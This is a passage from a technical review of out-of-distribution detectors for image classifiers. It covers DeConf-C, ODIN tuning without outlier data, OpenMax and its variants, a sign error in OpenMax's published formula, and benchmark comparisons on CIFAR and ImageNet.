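Training can reduce the loss by making the correct class's h larger or by making g smaller, which magnifies the differences between the logits. For a typical image of a class, h can easily become large, so g doesn't need to shrink as much. For an unusual image, h may stay small, and a small g can make up for it. An ordinary softmax depends only on h divided by g, so it can give a confident prediction in both cases. The detector therefore uses the largest h alone, which should stay low for unusual images. Hsu and colleagues hope that it also stays low for images from unknown classes.

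The cosine version, DeConf-C, was the most robust. The table shows the FPR95, in percent, of DeConf-C and ODIN on a DenseNet. Both DeConf-C and the version of ODIN in the fourth column use an ε chosen on ID images.

| Training set and OOD set | MSP | ODIN, tuned on OOD images | ODIN, tuned on ID images | DeConf-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet resized | 52.6 | 7.6 | 48.1 | 4.2 |
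| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 59.5 | 13.8 | 51.3 | 6.0 |
| CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet resized | 77.7 | 57.4 | 40.6 | 6.7 |
| CIFAR-100, SVHN | 81.1 | 29.4 | 64.7 | 23.0 |

Without OOD images for tuning, ODIN lost most of its advantage over MSP on CIFAR-10. The comparison is rough because Hsu and colleagues took the results in the third column from another paper, which trained the same type of network separately. Their own ODIN results on CIFAR-10 also varied between training runs, with a standard deviation of 16 points on resized TinyImageNet. This may explain why ODIN tuned on ID images came out ahead on one of the CIFAR-100 tests. ODIN tuned this way did much worse than MSP on a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10, with an AUROC of 63.9% against SVHN, compared with 87.7% for MSP.

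DeConf-C was much better than either form of ODIN, but it required a specially trained network and lowered accuracy slightly, from 77.0% to 75.9% for the DenseNet on CIFAR-100.

Hsu and colleagues also tested DeConf-C on the ResNet-34 with and without the perturbation. On CIFAR-100, the perturbation raised the average AUROC across eight OOD datasets from 94.2% to 96.2%. On CIFAR-10, the average barely changed, from 97.9% to 97.8%.

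Hsu and colleagues ran a harder test on DomainNet, which contains the same kinds of objects in several styles, such as photographs and sketches. They trained a classifier on photographs of 173 classes and again chose ε on ID images. The values are AUROC in percent.

| Test images | MSP | ODIN | DeConf-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of unknown classes | 75.1 | 69.9 | 69.8 |
| Sketches of known classes | 75.5 | 80.7 | 84.5 |
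| Sketches of unknown classes | 81.8 | 85.7 | 89.1 |

Both methods did better than MSP when the style changed but worse than it when only the classes were new. The usual definition treats a sketch of a known class as ID, so a detector should accept the images in the second row. The advantage of ODIN and DeConf-C on small-image benchmarks may therefore come partly from differences in how the pictures look. The test doesn't show whether ODIN's temperature or its perturbation made it do worse on new classes.

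### Tuning on held-out classes

More recently, Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, hold out some of the training classes and train a new network on the rest. Images from the held-out classes can then serve as simulated outsiders for this network.

They repeat this with different random choices of classes and look for the detector settings with the best average AUROC over all the new networks. To decide how many classes to hold out, they compare the results on newly drawn samples of images. They then use the chosen settings on the original network, which was trained on all the classes.

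The tests covered five detectors, including ReAct and ASH, but not ODIN. KNN measures the distance from an image's features to those of nearby training images, and PLF reshapes the activations using a curve with seven adjustable parameters. The table gives AUROC in percent, first with the usual tuning on a separate set of OOD images, then with tuning on held-out classes.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, near-OOD | ImageNet, near-OOD | ImageNet, far-OOD |
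|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 87.11 / 87.53 | 77.38 / 77.44 | 93.67 / 92.64 |
| ASH | 75.27 / 77.99 | 78.17 / 78.22 | 95.74 / 95.26 |
| KNN | 90.64 / 90.50 | 71.10 / 71.48 | 90.18 / 89.93 |
| PLF | 89.74 / 86.75 | 76.82 / 78.08 | 95.27 / 91.90 |

For ReAct, ASH and KNN, held-out classes worked about as well as real OOD images. PLF's performance dropped more, particularly on far-OOD images, probably because held-out classes come from the same collection as the training images and so resemble near-OOD images more than far-OOD ones.

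Mondal and colleagues also compared their method, tuning on held-out classes, with tuning on random noise and on adversarial examples. For ReAct on a network trained on CIFAR-100, noise did much worse than held-out classes, with an AUROC of 69.8% against CIFAR-10 compared with 78.2%. But on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, ReAct did best with noise on four of the five OOD datasets. The paper's text says that held-out classes were best for PLF on all five, though its table shows them ahead on only three.

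The method requires training many extra networks. Mondal and colleagues trained 50 for CIFAR-10 and 80 for CIFAR-100, because they tried several numbers of held-out classes and chose the classes at random ten times for each number. The deployed network stays unchanged, but someone with access only to the finished network couldn't tune a detector this way.

Held-out classes might be a bad choice for tuning ODIN. The experiment with 80 known and 20 unknown CIFAR-100 classes used nearly the same procedure, and its best settings were T = 1 and almost no perturbation. With those settings, ODIN would do little better than MSP on any outsiders. Yet on the DenseNet trained on those 80 classes, ODIN with T = 1,000 and ε = 0.002 reduced FPR95 on cropped TinyImageNet from 72.9% to 22.7%. No single setting was best for both near and far outsiders, so the choice of tuning images also affects which outsiders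 ODIN detects well.

Park and colleagues avoid the extra training by making artificial OOD examples from the logits. They take an ID image, set the logit of its correct class to minus infinity, and choose the setting that best separates the original logits from the altered ones. They use this method to tune their own detector, which rescales the features before scoring them. On CIFAR-10 the tuned setting matched their fixed one, but on CIFAR-100 its average AUROC was 79.8%, compared with 81.9% for the fixed setting.

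This shortcut would not work directly for ODIN. Removing the dog logit from image A leaves 6, −7 and −8. Three classes then share the probability instead of four, so the softmax score at T = 1,000 rises from 0.252 to 0.336. ODIN would therefore score the artificial outsider as more familiar than the real dog.

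## OpenMax: distances to class averages and an added unknown class

OpenMax stores the logits that training images of each class usually produce and compares a test image's logits with them. The energy score and ODIN use only the test image's logits, so they don't measure whether a dog logit of 5 is normal for a picture of a dog. When an image doesn't fit its most likely classes, OpenMax moves part of those classes' logits to an extra class called "unknown".

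The method has a fitting stage, which runs once on the training images, and a testing stage, which runs on every new image.

### Fitting a distance model for each class

Bendale and Boult call an image's list of logits its activation vector. They use the whole vector because the logits for related classes tend to rise together. For example, a photograph of a hammerhead shark also raises the logits for great white sharks, whales and large fish, but not those for birds or baseballs. Bendale and Boult expect most classes to have a fairly consistent pattern of logits.

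For each class, fitting has three steps:

1. Run the training images of the class through the network and keep those that it classifies correctly.
2. Average their activation vectors. The result is the mean activation vector of the class.
3. Measure the distance from each of these images to the mean, and fit a Weibull distribution to the 20 largest distances.

The number of distances used in the fit, here 20, is called the tail size. The fitted distribution converts any distance d into an outlier probability:

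p(d) = 1 − exp(−((d − τ)/λ)^κ)

where τ is a shift, λ sets the scale and κ sets the shape. Below τ the outlier probability is 0. This formula is the cumulative distribution function (CDF) of the Weibull distribution, which gives the share of the distribution that lies below d.

Suppose the dog pictures in the invented example have mean logits of 10, 2, −6 and −6. Image A, the real dog, has logits 9, 6, −7 and −8, so its Euclidean distance from this mean is √22, or 4.69. Image B, the outsider, has logits 5, −1, −2 and −2, so its distance is √66, or 8.12. With τ = 4.1, λ = 2.65 and κ = 2, the outlier probabilities for the dog class are 0.05 for image A and 0.90 for image B.

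OpenMax fits each class separately because some classes are more spread out than others. Bendale and Boult considered one distance limit for all classes but thought activation vectors varied too much between classes for that to work.

The fit uses only a small part of the training data. In the notes to their released code, Bendale and Boult describe an ImageNet class with 1,300 training images, of which the network classified 1,224 correctly. The 20 images with the largest distances make up 1.6% of those. An image in the middle of that group gets an outlier probability of about 0.5, while nearly all the other training images get a probability close to 0.

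Bendale and Boult measure distance by combining Euclidean distance with cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between two vectors. Cosine distance alone would miss an activation vector that points in the same direction as the class mean but is much longer. The combination worked best in their tests, though the other choices were only slightly worse.

### What extreme value theory supplies

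Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest and smallest values in a sample. Its central theorem is that if the largest of many independent draws, suitably rescaled, settles into a fixed distribution as the number of draws grows, that distribution must belong to one of three families. One of these is a form of the Weibull distribution. The theorem holds for almost any distribution of the draws, which is useful for OpenMax because the distribution of distances within a class is unknown.

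However, the theorem doesn't lead exactly to the formula OpenMax uses. The Weibull form for maxima has an upper limit, but the formula above is the form for minima, which has a lower limit and no upper one. The theorem also describes the single largest value in each of many samples, whereas OpenMax takes the 20 largest values from one sample. So the Weibull distribution is better seen as a flexible curve that fits the data than as a consequence of the theorem. Bendale and Boult also chose it because earlier work on predicting when recognition systems fail had found that it described those systems' scores well.

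The fit assumes that the distances are independent draws from one distribution and that one average can represent a class. A class with two typical appearances may break the second assumption, because its average lies between them. Bendale and Boult give the example of baseballs, which may be lying on a desk or leaving a pitcher's hand, and suggest storing several averages per class. They also argue that one average may be enough if the network has learned to recognise objects from any angle, because its logits should then change little with the view.

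The outlier probability only shows how an image's distance compares with those of the most unusual training images. The fit uses no outsiders, so this is not the probability that the image is an outsider.

### Moving activation to the unknown class

At test time, OpenMax changes the logits before applying the softmax:

1. Run the image through the network and take the α classes with the largest logits.
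2. For each of these classes, measure the distance from the image's activation vector to the class mean and compute the outlier probability p_i.
3. Multiply the logit by 1 − r_i p_i, where the rank weight r_i falls in equal steps from 1 for the top class to 1/α for the last of the α classes.
4. Add up everything removed from the logits and use the total as the logit of the unknown class.
5. Apply the softmax to all K + 1 logits.
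6. Reject the image if the unknown class has the highest probability, or if the highest probability is below a cut-off.

Bendale and Boult use rank weights because they expect the outlier probability to be meaningful only for the few highest-scoring classes. They keep the cut-off in the last step because an unknown object that is small, or that resembles a known class, can produce an activation vector that is near the class mean but has low values overall.

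The example uses α = 2, so the rank weights are 1 for the dog class and 0.5 for the cat class. Suppose the outlier probability for the cat class is 0.9 for image A and 0.8 for image B. For image A, the dog logit becomes 9 × (1 − 0.05) = 8.55 and the cat logit becomes 6 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.9) = 3.3. The amounts removed from the two logits are added to give the unknown class a logit of 0.45 + 2.7 = 3.15.

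| | Image A (ID) | Image B (OOD) |
|---|---|---|
| Dog logit, before and after | 9 → 8.55 | 5 → 0.5 |
| Cat logit, before and after | 6 → 3.3 | −1 → −0.6 |
| Truck and ship logits, unchanged | −7, −8 | −2, −2 |
| Unknown logit | 3.15 | 4.1 |
| Probability of dog | 0.990 | 0.026 |
| Probability of unknown | 0.004 | 0.96 |

OpenMax accepts the dog and rejects the outsider, which MSP ranked the wrong way round.

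Most of image A's unknown logit came from the cat class, because the image is an unlikely cat. But any good picture of a dog should be an unlikely cat, so this isn't evidence that the image belongs to no class. With a large α, these contributions can add up. Suppose a typical image has a top logit of 15 and nine other logits of 5, with an outlier probability of 0 for its own class and 1 for the other nine. At α = 10, the nine classes' rank weights add up to 4.5, so the unknown logit is 22.5 and OpenMax rejects the image.

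OpenMax can also change the predicted class of an image that it accepts, because it may shrink the top logit below the second. The energy score and ODIN do not change the prediction.

Using OpenMax as an OOD detector requires one score per image. According to *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.openmax.torch*, the pytorch-ood software library for OOD detection uses the activation of the unknown class, and sets the tail size to 25 and α to 10 by default. The choice of score matters because the unknown logits of images A and B in the example are fairly close, at 3.15 and 4.1, while their unknown probabilities are far apart.

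### An error in the printed formula

The formula for the multiplier in Bendale and Boult's paper doesn't match their description of the method. Leaving out the shift τ, the paper multiplies the logit of the class ranked i by

1 − ((α − i)/α) × exp(−(d/λ)^κ)

For an image far from the class mean, the exponential is close to 0, so the multiplier is close to 1 and the logit barely changes. For an image exactly at the mean, the exponential is 1, and with α = 10 the top logit falls by 90%. The formula therefore lowers the logit most for the most typical images. In the text, however, Bendale and Boult describe the core of the method as the Weibull CDF, which is 1 minus this exponential and grows with distance.

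The printed rank weights differ too. With α = 2, (α − i)/α is 0.5 for the top class and 0 for the second, so OpenMax would revise only one logit, even though α is meant to be the number revised.

The printed formula, applied literally to the example, gives image A an unknown probability of 0.12 and image B one of 0.01. It also cuts image A's dog logit from 9 to about 4.7, below the cat logit of 6, so the predicted class changes from dog to cat.

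The released code uses the version described in the steps above. It multiplies each logit by 1 minus the product of the rank weight and the Weibull CDF. Its rank weights are (α + 1 − i)/α, which gives 1 and 0.5 when α = 2. The mistake probably arose because Bendale and Boult wrote the outlier probability, 1 − exp(−(d/λ)^κ), where they meant 1 minus it.

The same error appears in the conference version that Bendale and Boult published in 2016 and in *Generative OpenMax for Multi-Class Open Set Classification* (Ge, Demyanov and colleagues, 2017). *MetaMax* (Lyu, Gutierrez and Beksi, 2022) uses the same expression with a logit in place of the distance. Both later papers also refer to the Weibull CDF in their text. Anyone who programs OpenMax from the equation alone will get a detector that works backwards.

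### Negative logits shift the wrong way

Even the correct formula has a flaw, because multiplying a negative logit by a number between 0 and 1 raises it instead of lowering it. The finding that image B is probably not a cat therefore raises its cat logit from −1 to −0.6. The "removed" amount, −0.4, is added to the unknown logit and lowers it from 4.5 to 4.1. If OpenMax had revised only the dog logit, image B's unknown probability would have been 0.975 instead of 0.961.

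A larger α makes this worse in the example. With α = 4 and outlier probabilities of 1 for the truck and ship classes, the stronger evidence against every known class lowers image B's unknown probability to 0.79.

The result also depends on where zero lies on the logit scale. Subtracting 8 from every logit of every image would leave the softmax probabilities unchanged. It would also leave the Euclidean distances unchanged, because the class means would move by the same amount. But image B's dog logit would become −3, which OpenMax would raise to −0.3, and its unknown logit would be −6.3. The unknown probability would fall from 0.96 to 0.002, and OpenMax would accept the outsider as a dog with a probability of 0.99.

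Weight decay usually keeps the mean logit nearly constant, which limits such shifts. The largest logit is then normally positive, so the top class at least moves in the right direction. Lower-ranked classes among the top α can still have negative logits, particularly when the classifier has few classes.

### The theorem about open space risk

Bendale and Boult present a theorem that OpenMax limits open space risk, the risk of assigning a known class to inputs that lie far from all the training examples. A cut-off on the softmax doesn't limit this risk, because raising the largest logit always raises the probability of its class, however far the activation vector moves from anything seen in training.

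The theorem states that a cut-off on OpenMax's unknown probability limits open space risk, with distance measured between activation vectors. In the proof, the outlier probability grows with distance, so support for a known class decreases as the activation vector moves away from the class mean. Bendale and Boult had already proved that a cut-off on a score that decreases in this way limits open space risk.

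The theorem doesn't guarantee that OpenMax will reject a particular unknown object, or any given share of unknown objects. Distance between activation vectors is different from distance between images. If the network maps a picture of an unknown animal close to the average activation vector for dogs, OpenMax may accept the picture. The theorem also gives no error rate for images at moderate distances, where most real out-of-distribution images probably lie.

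Even the limited guarantee fails when the logits are negative. An activation vector of −1,000, −1,001, −1,002 and −1,003 is so far from every class mean in the example that all its outlier probabilities are 1. With α = 2, OpenMax multiplies the top logit by 0, which raises it to 0, and gives the unknown class −1,000 − 500.5 = −1,500.5. The top class then gets a probability of almost exactly 1. The proof leaves out this case because it assumes the weighting always moves logits in the same direction. A network whose logits always average exactly zero can't produce such a vector, because its largest logit is never negative.

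### The AlexNet test

Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on AlexNet, an early deep network that classifies about 57% of ImageNet's validation images correctly. They used 80,000 images of three kinds:

- 50,000 validation images from ImageNet's 1,000 classes;
- 15,000 photographs from about 360 classes that were in the 2010 version of ImageNet but not in the 2012 version, which AlexNet learned;
- 15,000 fooling images, 15 for each class.

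Fooling images are artificial pictures that people can't recognise but that a network assigns to a class with near certainty. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune made them for an earlier paper, either with an evolutionary algorithm or by adjusting the pixels step by step to raise the probability of one class.

AlexNet processes ten crops of each image, so Bendale and Boult fitted a separate mean and Weibull distribution for each class at each crop position, 10,000 fits in total. They then averaged the OpenMax probabilities over the ten crops.

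With the best cut-off for each method, OpenMax handled 3,450 more images correctly than softmax with a cut-off, and 9,847 more than AlexNet without one. Bendale and Boult report gains of "nearly 4.3%" and 12.3%, which must be these differences as percentages of the 80,000 test images.

The gain in F-measure, the paper's main metric, was smaller. All the plotted values lie between about 0.56 and 0.60, so OpenMax gained at most about 0.04 over thresholded softmax. Its F-measure of 0.595 was much higher than the 0.407 reached by an older open-set method, a set of linear classifiers trained on the same logits.

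The F-measure used here also gives only a light penalty to detectors that reject too much. Bendale and Boult count correctly classified validation images, misclassified validation images, and accepted images from outside the known classes. As they describe it, a wrongly rejected validation image appears in none of these counts, so the detector loses a correct answer without adding an error.

### Why fooling images are the easier half

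Half the out-of-distribution images in the test were fooling images, and OpenMax rejected these much more reliably than it rejected photographs of unknown classes. Creating a fooling image raises the probability of one class without adjusting the logits of related classes. A fooling image for "hammerhead shark" may have a high hammerhead logit but lack the usual response in the logits for other sharks and whales, so its activation vector is far from the hammerhead mean. Some fooling images had very low logits for many classes, probably because lowering the other logits also raises a softmax probability.

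A system that sorts ordinary photographs is unlikely to receive such images by accident, so the overall gain of 4.3% probably overstates how much OpenMax would help against ordinary unknown objects. The gain also does not show that OpenMax resists deliberate deception. *Adversarial Robustness* (Rozsa, Günther and Boult, 2017) found that images altered to imitate the class means fool OpenMax about as easily as they fool softmax.

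### Tail size and the number of revised classes

A larger tail size made OpenMax reject more fooling images and more photographs of unknown classes, but also more images of known classes. A larger tail includes training images closer to the class mean, so the fitted distribution shifts towards the mean and gives more images of every kind a high outlier probability. The F-measure was highest at a tail size of 20.

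The best α was 10. Lower values reduced the F-measure, and higher values made almost no difference. Bendale and Boult think higher values had little effect because classes ranked below tenth have very small logits. The small effect also suggests that accumulated contributions from other classes did not dominate on AlexNet, since otherwise a higher α would have caused many more false rejections. On a network with only ten classes, α = 10 would revise every logit, including the negative ones.

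### Close relatives of known classes

Bendale and Boult acknowledge that OpenMax is unlikely to reject an unknown class that differs only in detail from a known one. One of their examples is a picture of a subway train, a class that AlexNet had not learned. Softmax labelled it a streetcar with a probability of 0.52, and OpenMax did the same with a probability of 0.64. The picture's activation vector was presumably close to that of a typical streetcar.

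OpenMax also makes errors on known classes. Softmax correctly identified a police van with a probability of 0.65, but OpenMax classified it as an ambulance. A picture of a gyromitra, a kind of mushroom, had a softmax probability of 0.9991 for the correct class, yet OpenMax rejected it as unknown.

Many of the known images that OpenMax rejected were ones that AlexNet had misclassified, especially pictures containing more than one object. One picture showed an agama, a kind of lizard, and a jeep. OpenMax rejected it because it was too far from the average agama picture. When Bendale and Boult cropped it into two pictures, OpenMax recognised the agama in one and the jeep in the other. Rejecting the original counted as an error in the test, but the rejection might be useful to a person reviewing rejected images.

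### Generative OpenMax: training on artificial outsiders

OpenMax builds its unknown class entirely from the logits of known classes. Ge and colleagues instead train the network to recognise an unknown class, using artificial images as examples. Their method, Generative OpenMax or G-OpenMax, has four steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the known classes.
2. Train a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network makes images and another tries to tell them from real ones. The image-making network takes a class label as input.
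3. Generate images from random mixtures of class labels, and keep those that the ordinary classifier does not assign to the class with the largest share in the mixture.
4. Train a new classifier on the known classes plus the artificial images as an extra class, then fit and apply OpenMax to all K + 1 classes.

G-OpenMax needs a new classifier, so it is no longer a post-hoc method. It also assumes that unknown classes share features with the known ones. For example, mixing handwritten digits can produce a plausible new symbol but not a photograph of a car.

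Ge and colleagues tested G-OpenMax on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with six digits known and four unknown. They also used HASYv2, a set of handwritten symbols, with 60 known and 35 unknown classes. At the best cut-offs, G-OpenMax was nearly 10 percentage points more accurate than OpenMax on images of unknown classes.

Much of that gain may come from the artificial images alone. On MNIST, an ordinary softmax classifier trained on the same images was competitive with OpenMax, even though it used no class means or Weibull fits.

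The method brought no obvious improvement on photographs when Ge and colleagues repeated Bendale and Boult's ImageNet experiment. The GAN produced objects with unrealistic colours and shapes, or images that showed only one of the mixed classes. Ge and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's classes are too varied to share many features, so mixing them is little better than blending the pixels of two photographs.

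### MetaMax: replacing distances with the other logits

MetaMax, by Lyu and colleagues, keeps the classifier unchanged but removes the class means and distances. OpenMax computes only one distance for each training image, so a small class may have too few extreme distances for a good fit. MetaMax instead uses the logits of all the classes except the correct one, which gives K − 1 values per image. For each class, it pools these values over all the correctly classified training images and fits a Weibull distribution to the largest ones.

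At test time, MetaMax revises the largest logits as OpenMax does but leaves the top one unchanged, so the unknown class receives activation only from the other classes.

MetaMax seems to miss outsiders that resemble only one known class. Image B, for example, has a dog logit of 5 and negative logits for everything else. MetaMax would leave the 5 unchanged, and the unknown class could receive at most 0 from the other logits. The unknown probability would stay below 1%, so MetaMax would accept the outsider. The method should work better on outsiders that resemble several known classes.

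Lyu and colleagues nevertheless report higher F1 scores (another name for the F-measure) than OpenMax in all 12 of their comparisons, which cover three types of network and four datasets. The gains range from 0.024 to 0.066. These are the results for a DenseNet:

| Dataset | Softmax | OpenMax | MetaMax |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.644 | 0.758 | 0.813 |
| SVHN | 0.682 | 0.815 | 0.846 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.547 | 0.669 | 0.711 |
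| TinyImageNet | 0.512 | 0.627 | 0.683 |

For the three ten-class datasets, six randomly chosen classes were treated as known and the other four as unknown. For TinyImageNet, 20 of the 200 classes were known. The softmax column looks like a weak baseline. In the plots, softmax does no better than guessing at picking out the unknown class, which suggests that it had no cut-off for rejecting images.

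Changing the number of values used in MetaMax's Weibull fit from 2 to 30 moved its F1 score on CIFAR-10 only between 0.7109 and 0.7114. Two values can't describe the shape of a tail, so the gain over OpenMax probably doesn't come from a more accurate fit, as Lyu and colleagues suggest.

They also report an AUROC of 93.8% for MetaMax on CIFAR-10, compared with 67.5% for G-OpenMax and 97.3% for the best method in their table. Their appendix plots a separate curve for each known class and one for the unknown class. If the 93.8% is an average over all these curves, it partly measures ordinary classification and isn't comparable with the other methods' results.

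### OpenMax on larger and harder tests

In *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques*, Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues (2024) tested OpenMax on ResNet-50 networks trained on subsets of ImageNet. In one test, the known classes were all of ImageNet's dog classes, and the unknown images showed clearly different things, such as vehicles, devices and food. A smaller test used some of the hunting dog classes as known classes and images of other four-legged animals as unknowns.

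Their main measure is the percentage of known-class images that the system both accepts and labels correctly. They report it at cut-offs that accept 0.1%, 1% and 10% of the unknown images. The table gives results for networks trained in the ordinary way, on known classes only.

| Unknown images | Score | AUROC | Correct at 0.1% | Correct at 1% | Correct at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles, devices, food | MSP | 88.1 | 7.7 | 31.9 | 55.0 |
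| Vehicles, devices, food | Maximum logit | 96.9 | 14.2 | 50.3 | 65.6 |
| Vehicles, devices, food | OpenMax | 92.0 | 27.9 | 55.4 | 61.6 |
| Other four-legged animals | MSP | 77.3 | – | 18.9 | 44.0 |
| Other four-legged animals | Maximum logit | 85.2 | 4.3 | 28.0 | 50.1 |
| Other four-legged animals | OpenMax | 75.9 | 8.3 | 17.3 | 41.6 |

The value for MSP is probably missing because too many unknown images had a probability of almost exactly 1 for any cut-off to reject 99.9% of them.

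OpenMax was the best of the three at strict cut-offs when the unknown images showed plainly different objects. When the system could let through only one unknown image in 1,000, OpenMax correctly handled about twice as many dogs as the maximum logit did. The maximum logit, a simpler score, had the higher AUROC because it did better at looser cut-offs, but a designer who can tolerate very few false acceptances might still choose OpenMax.

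Against other animals, OpenMax was slightly worse than MSP and much worse than the maximum logit at the 1% and 10% cut-offs. This agrees with Bendale and Boult's warning about close relatives of known classes. OpenMax was ahead at 0.1%, but so few images pass that cut-off that the difference may not mean much.

Bisgin and colleagues changed OpenMax to measure cosine distances between features, while Bendale and Boult used the logits. They also multiplied the training distances by a factor between 1.5 and 2.3, which moves the fitted distribution outwards. They chose the settings on validation images that included unknown classes other than those in the table. These images gave OpenMax some help that MSP and the maximum logit don't need.

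On these ordinarily trained networks, OpenMax gave its best validation results with tail sizes of 750 or 1,000, compared with 20 in the original paper. ImageNet has about 1,000 to 1,300 training images per class, so a "tail" of 1,000 covers most of a class and sometimes all of it. The fitted Weibull distribution then describes the usual distances within the class, and extreme value theory no longer applies.

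OpenMax also did better when Bisgin and colleagues trained the network on images from extra classes, with a loss similar to that of Outlier Exposure. With vehicles, devices and food as the unknown images, the share of dogs that OpenMax handled correctly at the 0.1% cut-off rose from 27.9% to 36.2%. With other animals as the unknown images, the share at the 1% cut-off rose from 17.3% to 26.5%, almost the same as the 26.6% that the maximum logit reached on the same network.

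## How the three methods compare on the same networks

The papers that introduced OpenMax, ODIN and the energy score used different networks, test images and measures, so readers can't compare their results directly. In OpenOOD v1.5, Zhang and colleagues ran all three methods on the same trained networks. On networks trained on ImageNet, all three detected far-OOD images better than maximum softmax probability (MSP) did, but none did so for near-OOD images.

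Yixuan Li co-wrote the benchmark paper as well as the ODIN and energy papers, so these modest results don't come from competitors of those two methods.

### Networks and test images

The benchmark has four training sets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, the full ImageNet with 1,000 classes (ImageNet-1K), and a subset with 200 of those classes (ImageNet-200). Zhang and colleagues trained three ResNet-18 networks with ordinary cross-entropy on each of the three smaller sets and averaged the results. For ImageNet-1K they used a single pretrained ResNet-50 from the torchvision library, so those results don't measure how much the scores vary between training runs.

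| Training set | Near-OOD images | Far-OOD images | Images for tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | 1,000 from 20 other Tiny ImageNet classes |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | 1,000 from 20 other Tiny ImageNet classes |
| ImageNet-200 and ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | 1,763 held out from OpenImage-O |

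SSB-hard contains 49,000 pictures from 980 classes of a larger version of ImageNet, and NINCO contains 5,879 hand-picked pictures. Zhang and colleagues chose tuning images whose classes don't appear in the tests. Detectors with adjustable settings use the values that give the best AUROC on those images.

### The main results

The table gives AUROC in percent, averaged over the datasets in each group.

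| Training set and OOD group | MSP | Maximum logit | Energy score | ODIN | OpenMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, near-OOD | 88.03 | 87.52 | 87.58 | 82.87 | 87.62 |
| CIFAR-10, far-OOD | 90.73 | 91.10 | 91.21 | 87.96 | 89.62 |
| CIFAR-100, near-OOD | 80.27 | 81.05 | 80.91 | 79.90 | 76.41 |
| CIFAR-100, far-OOD | 77.76 | – | 79.77 | 79.28 | 79.48 |
| ImageNet-200, near-OOD | 83.34 | 82.90 | 82.50 | 80.27 | 80.27 |
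| ImageNet-200, far-OOD | 90.13 | 91.11 | 90.86 | 91.71 | 90.20 |
| ImageNet-1K, near-OOD | 76.02 | 76.46 | 75.89 | 74.75 | 74.77 |
| ImageNet-1K, far-OOD | 85.23 | 89.57 | 89.47 | 89.47 | 89.26 |

On ImageNet-1K, each of the three methods raised far-OOD AUROC by about four points over MSP, which cut the share of wrongly ranked pairs from 14.8% to less than 11%. On near-OOD images, ODIN and OpenMax were about 1.3 points worse than MSP. The energy score was only 0.13 points worse, which is too little to matter with a single network.

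The other training sets mostly follow the same pattern. Across all four training sets, the three methods beat MSP in 10 of 12 far-OOD comparisons but in only one of 12 near-OOD comparisons. In the near-OOD win, the energy score led by 0.64 points on CIFAR-100, several times the variation between training runs. The two far-OOD exceptions were ODIN and OpenMax on CIFAR-10. Some of the 10 far-OOD wins are too small to matter much, such as OpenMax's lead of 0.07 points on ImageNet-200.

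The maximum logit did about as well as the energy score everywhere, as the earlier bounds on their difference suggest. It is the second-simplest score in the table, after MSP. On near-OOD images, it beat both ODIN and OpenMax for three of the four training sets. On the fourth, CIFAR-10, OpenMax led it by 0.1 points.

The split between near-OOD and far-OOD images may arise because they differ from the known classes in different ways. An unknown animal may share features with several known animals, so several logits are high and close together. MSP is then low, but the maximum logit stays high, and each other logit close to it raises the energy score a little more. A texture or a house number may have few features of any known class, so all its logits are low. The energy score is then low enough to reject the image even if one logit stands out from the rest.

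### ODIN's loss on CIFAR-10

ODIN scored 5.2 points below MSP on near-OOD detection for CIFAR-10, the largest loss in the table. Its score also varied more between training runs, with a standard deviation of 1.85 points, compared with 0.25 for MSP.

ODIN's loss probably comes from the settings the benchmark tried. With T = 1 and no change to the image, ODIN is identical to MSP. The tuning images for CIFAR-10 came from Tiny ImageNet, one of the two near-OOD collections, so a search that included those settings should have reached an AUROC of about 88%. The result is therefore stronger evidence against ODIN's usual settings than against ODIN in general.

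Zhang and colleagues also tested softmax at the much lower temperature that Guo and colleagues use for calibration. This beat ordinary MSP in all eight comparisons, by 0.06 to 2.33 points. On ImageNet-1K it scored 77.14% on near-OOD images, higher than every method in the table, and 87.56% on far-OOD images, lower than every method except MSP. Choosing the temperature requires only labelled in-distribution (ID) images, and the method needs no backward pass.

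Generalized ODIN, the version that trains a network with a separate divisor for each image, did very well on small images, with a far-OOD AUROC of 95.51% on CIFAR-10 and 85.67% on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet-1K, it reached 70.77% for near-OOD images and 85.51% for far-OOD images, both about four points below ordinary ODIN. It also lowered classification accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 77.25% to 74.46%.

### Results for each ImageNet test set

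Averages don't show which images account for the energy score's gain, but Lee and Kang's *Dataset identity, not novelty* (2026) reports results for each dataset separately, using the same torchvision ResNet-50. Lee and Kang propose a rival detector, so they had an interest in the comparison, but their near-OOD results for MSP and the energy score match the benchmark's to within 0.01 points. Their far-OOD results are about 0.7 points lower for both methods, probably because the two groups used slightly different collections of images. All values are percentages.

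| OOD set | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, energy | FPR95, MSP | FPR95, energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard (near) | 72.08 | 72.07 | 85.04 | 84.45 |
| NINCO (near) | 79.94 | 79.69 | 76.35 | 77.66 |
| iNaturalist (far) | 88.41 | 90.63 | 52.85 | 53.72 |
| Textures (far) | 80.43 | 86.72 | 66.26 | 52.50 |
| OpenImage-O (far) | 84.85 | 89.02 | 64.10 | 57.73 |

The energy score helped most on Textures, whose close-ups often show no object. On iNaturalist, it improved AUROC by two points over MSP but accepted slightly more out-of-distribution images when the threshold was set to accept 95% of in-distribution images.

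Both scores are poor in absolute terms. At that cut-off they accept more than three quarters of NINCO's images and about 85% of SSB-hard's.

### Why the original gains shrank

The original papers reported much larger improvements, partly because of the measure they emphasised. FPR95 can change a lot when AUROC hardly changes, as it did for the energy score on CIFAR-10, so a benchmark that reports AUROC makes the same improvement look much smaller. But the energy score's improvement was also smaller when measured by FPR95. On the ImageNet ResNet-50, it lowered average FPR95 by less than four points, compared with 18 in the original CIFAR-10 test.

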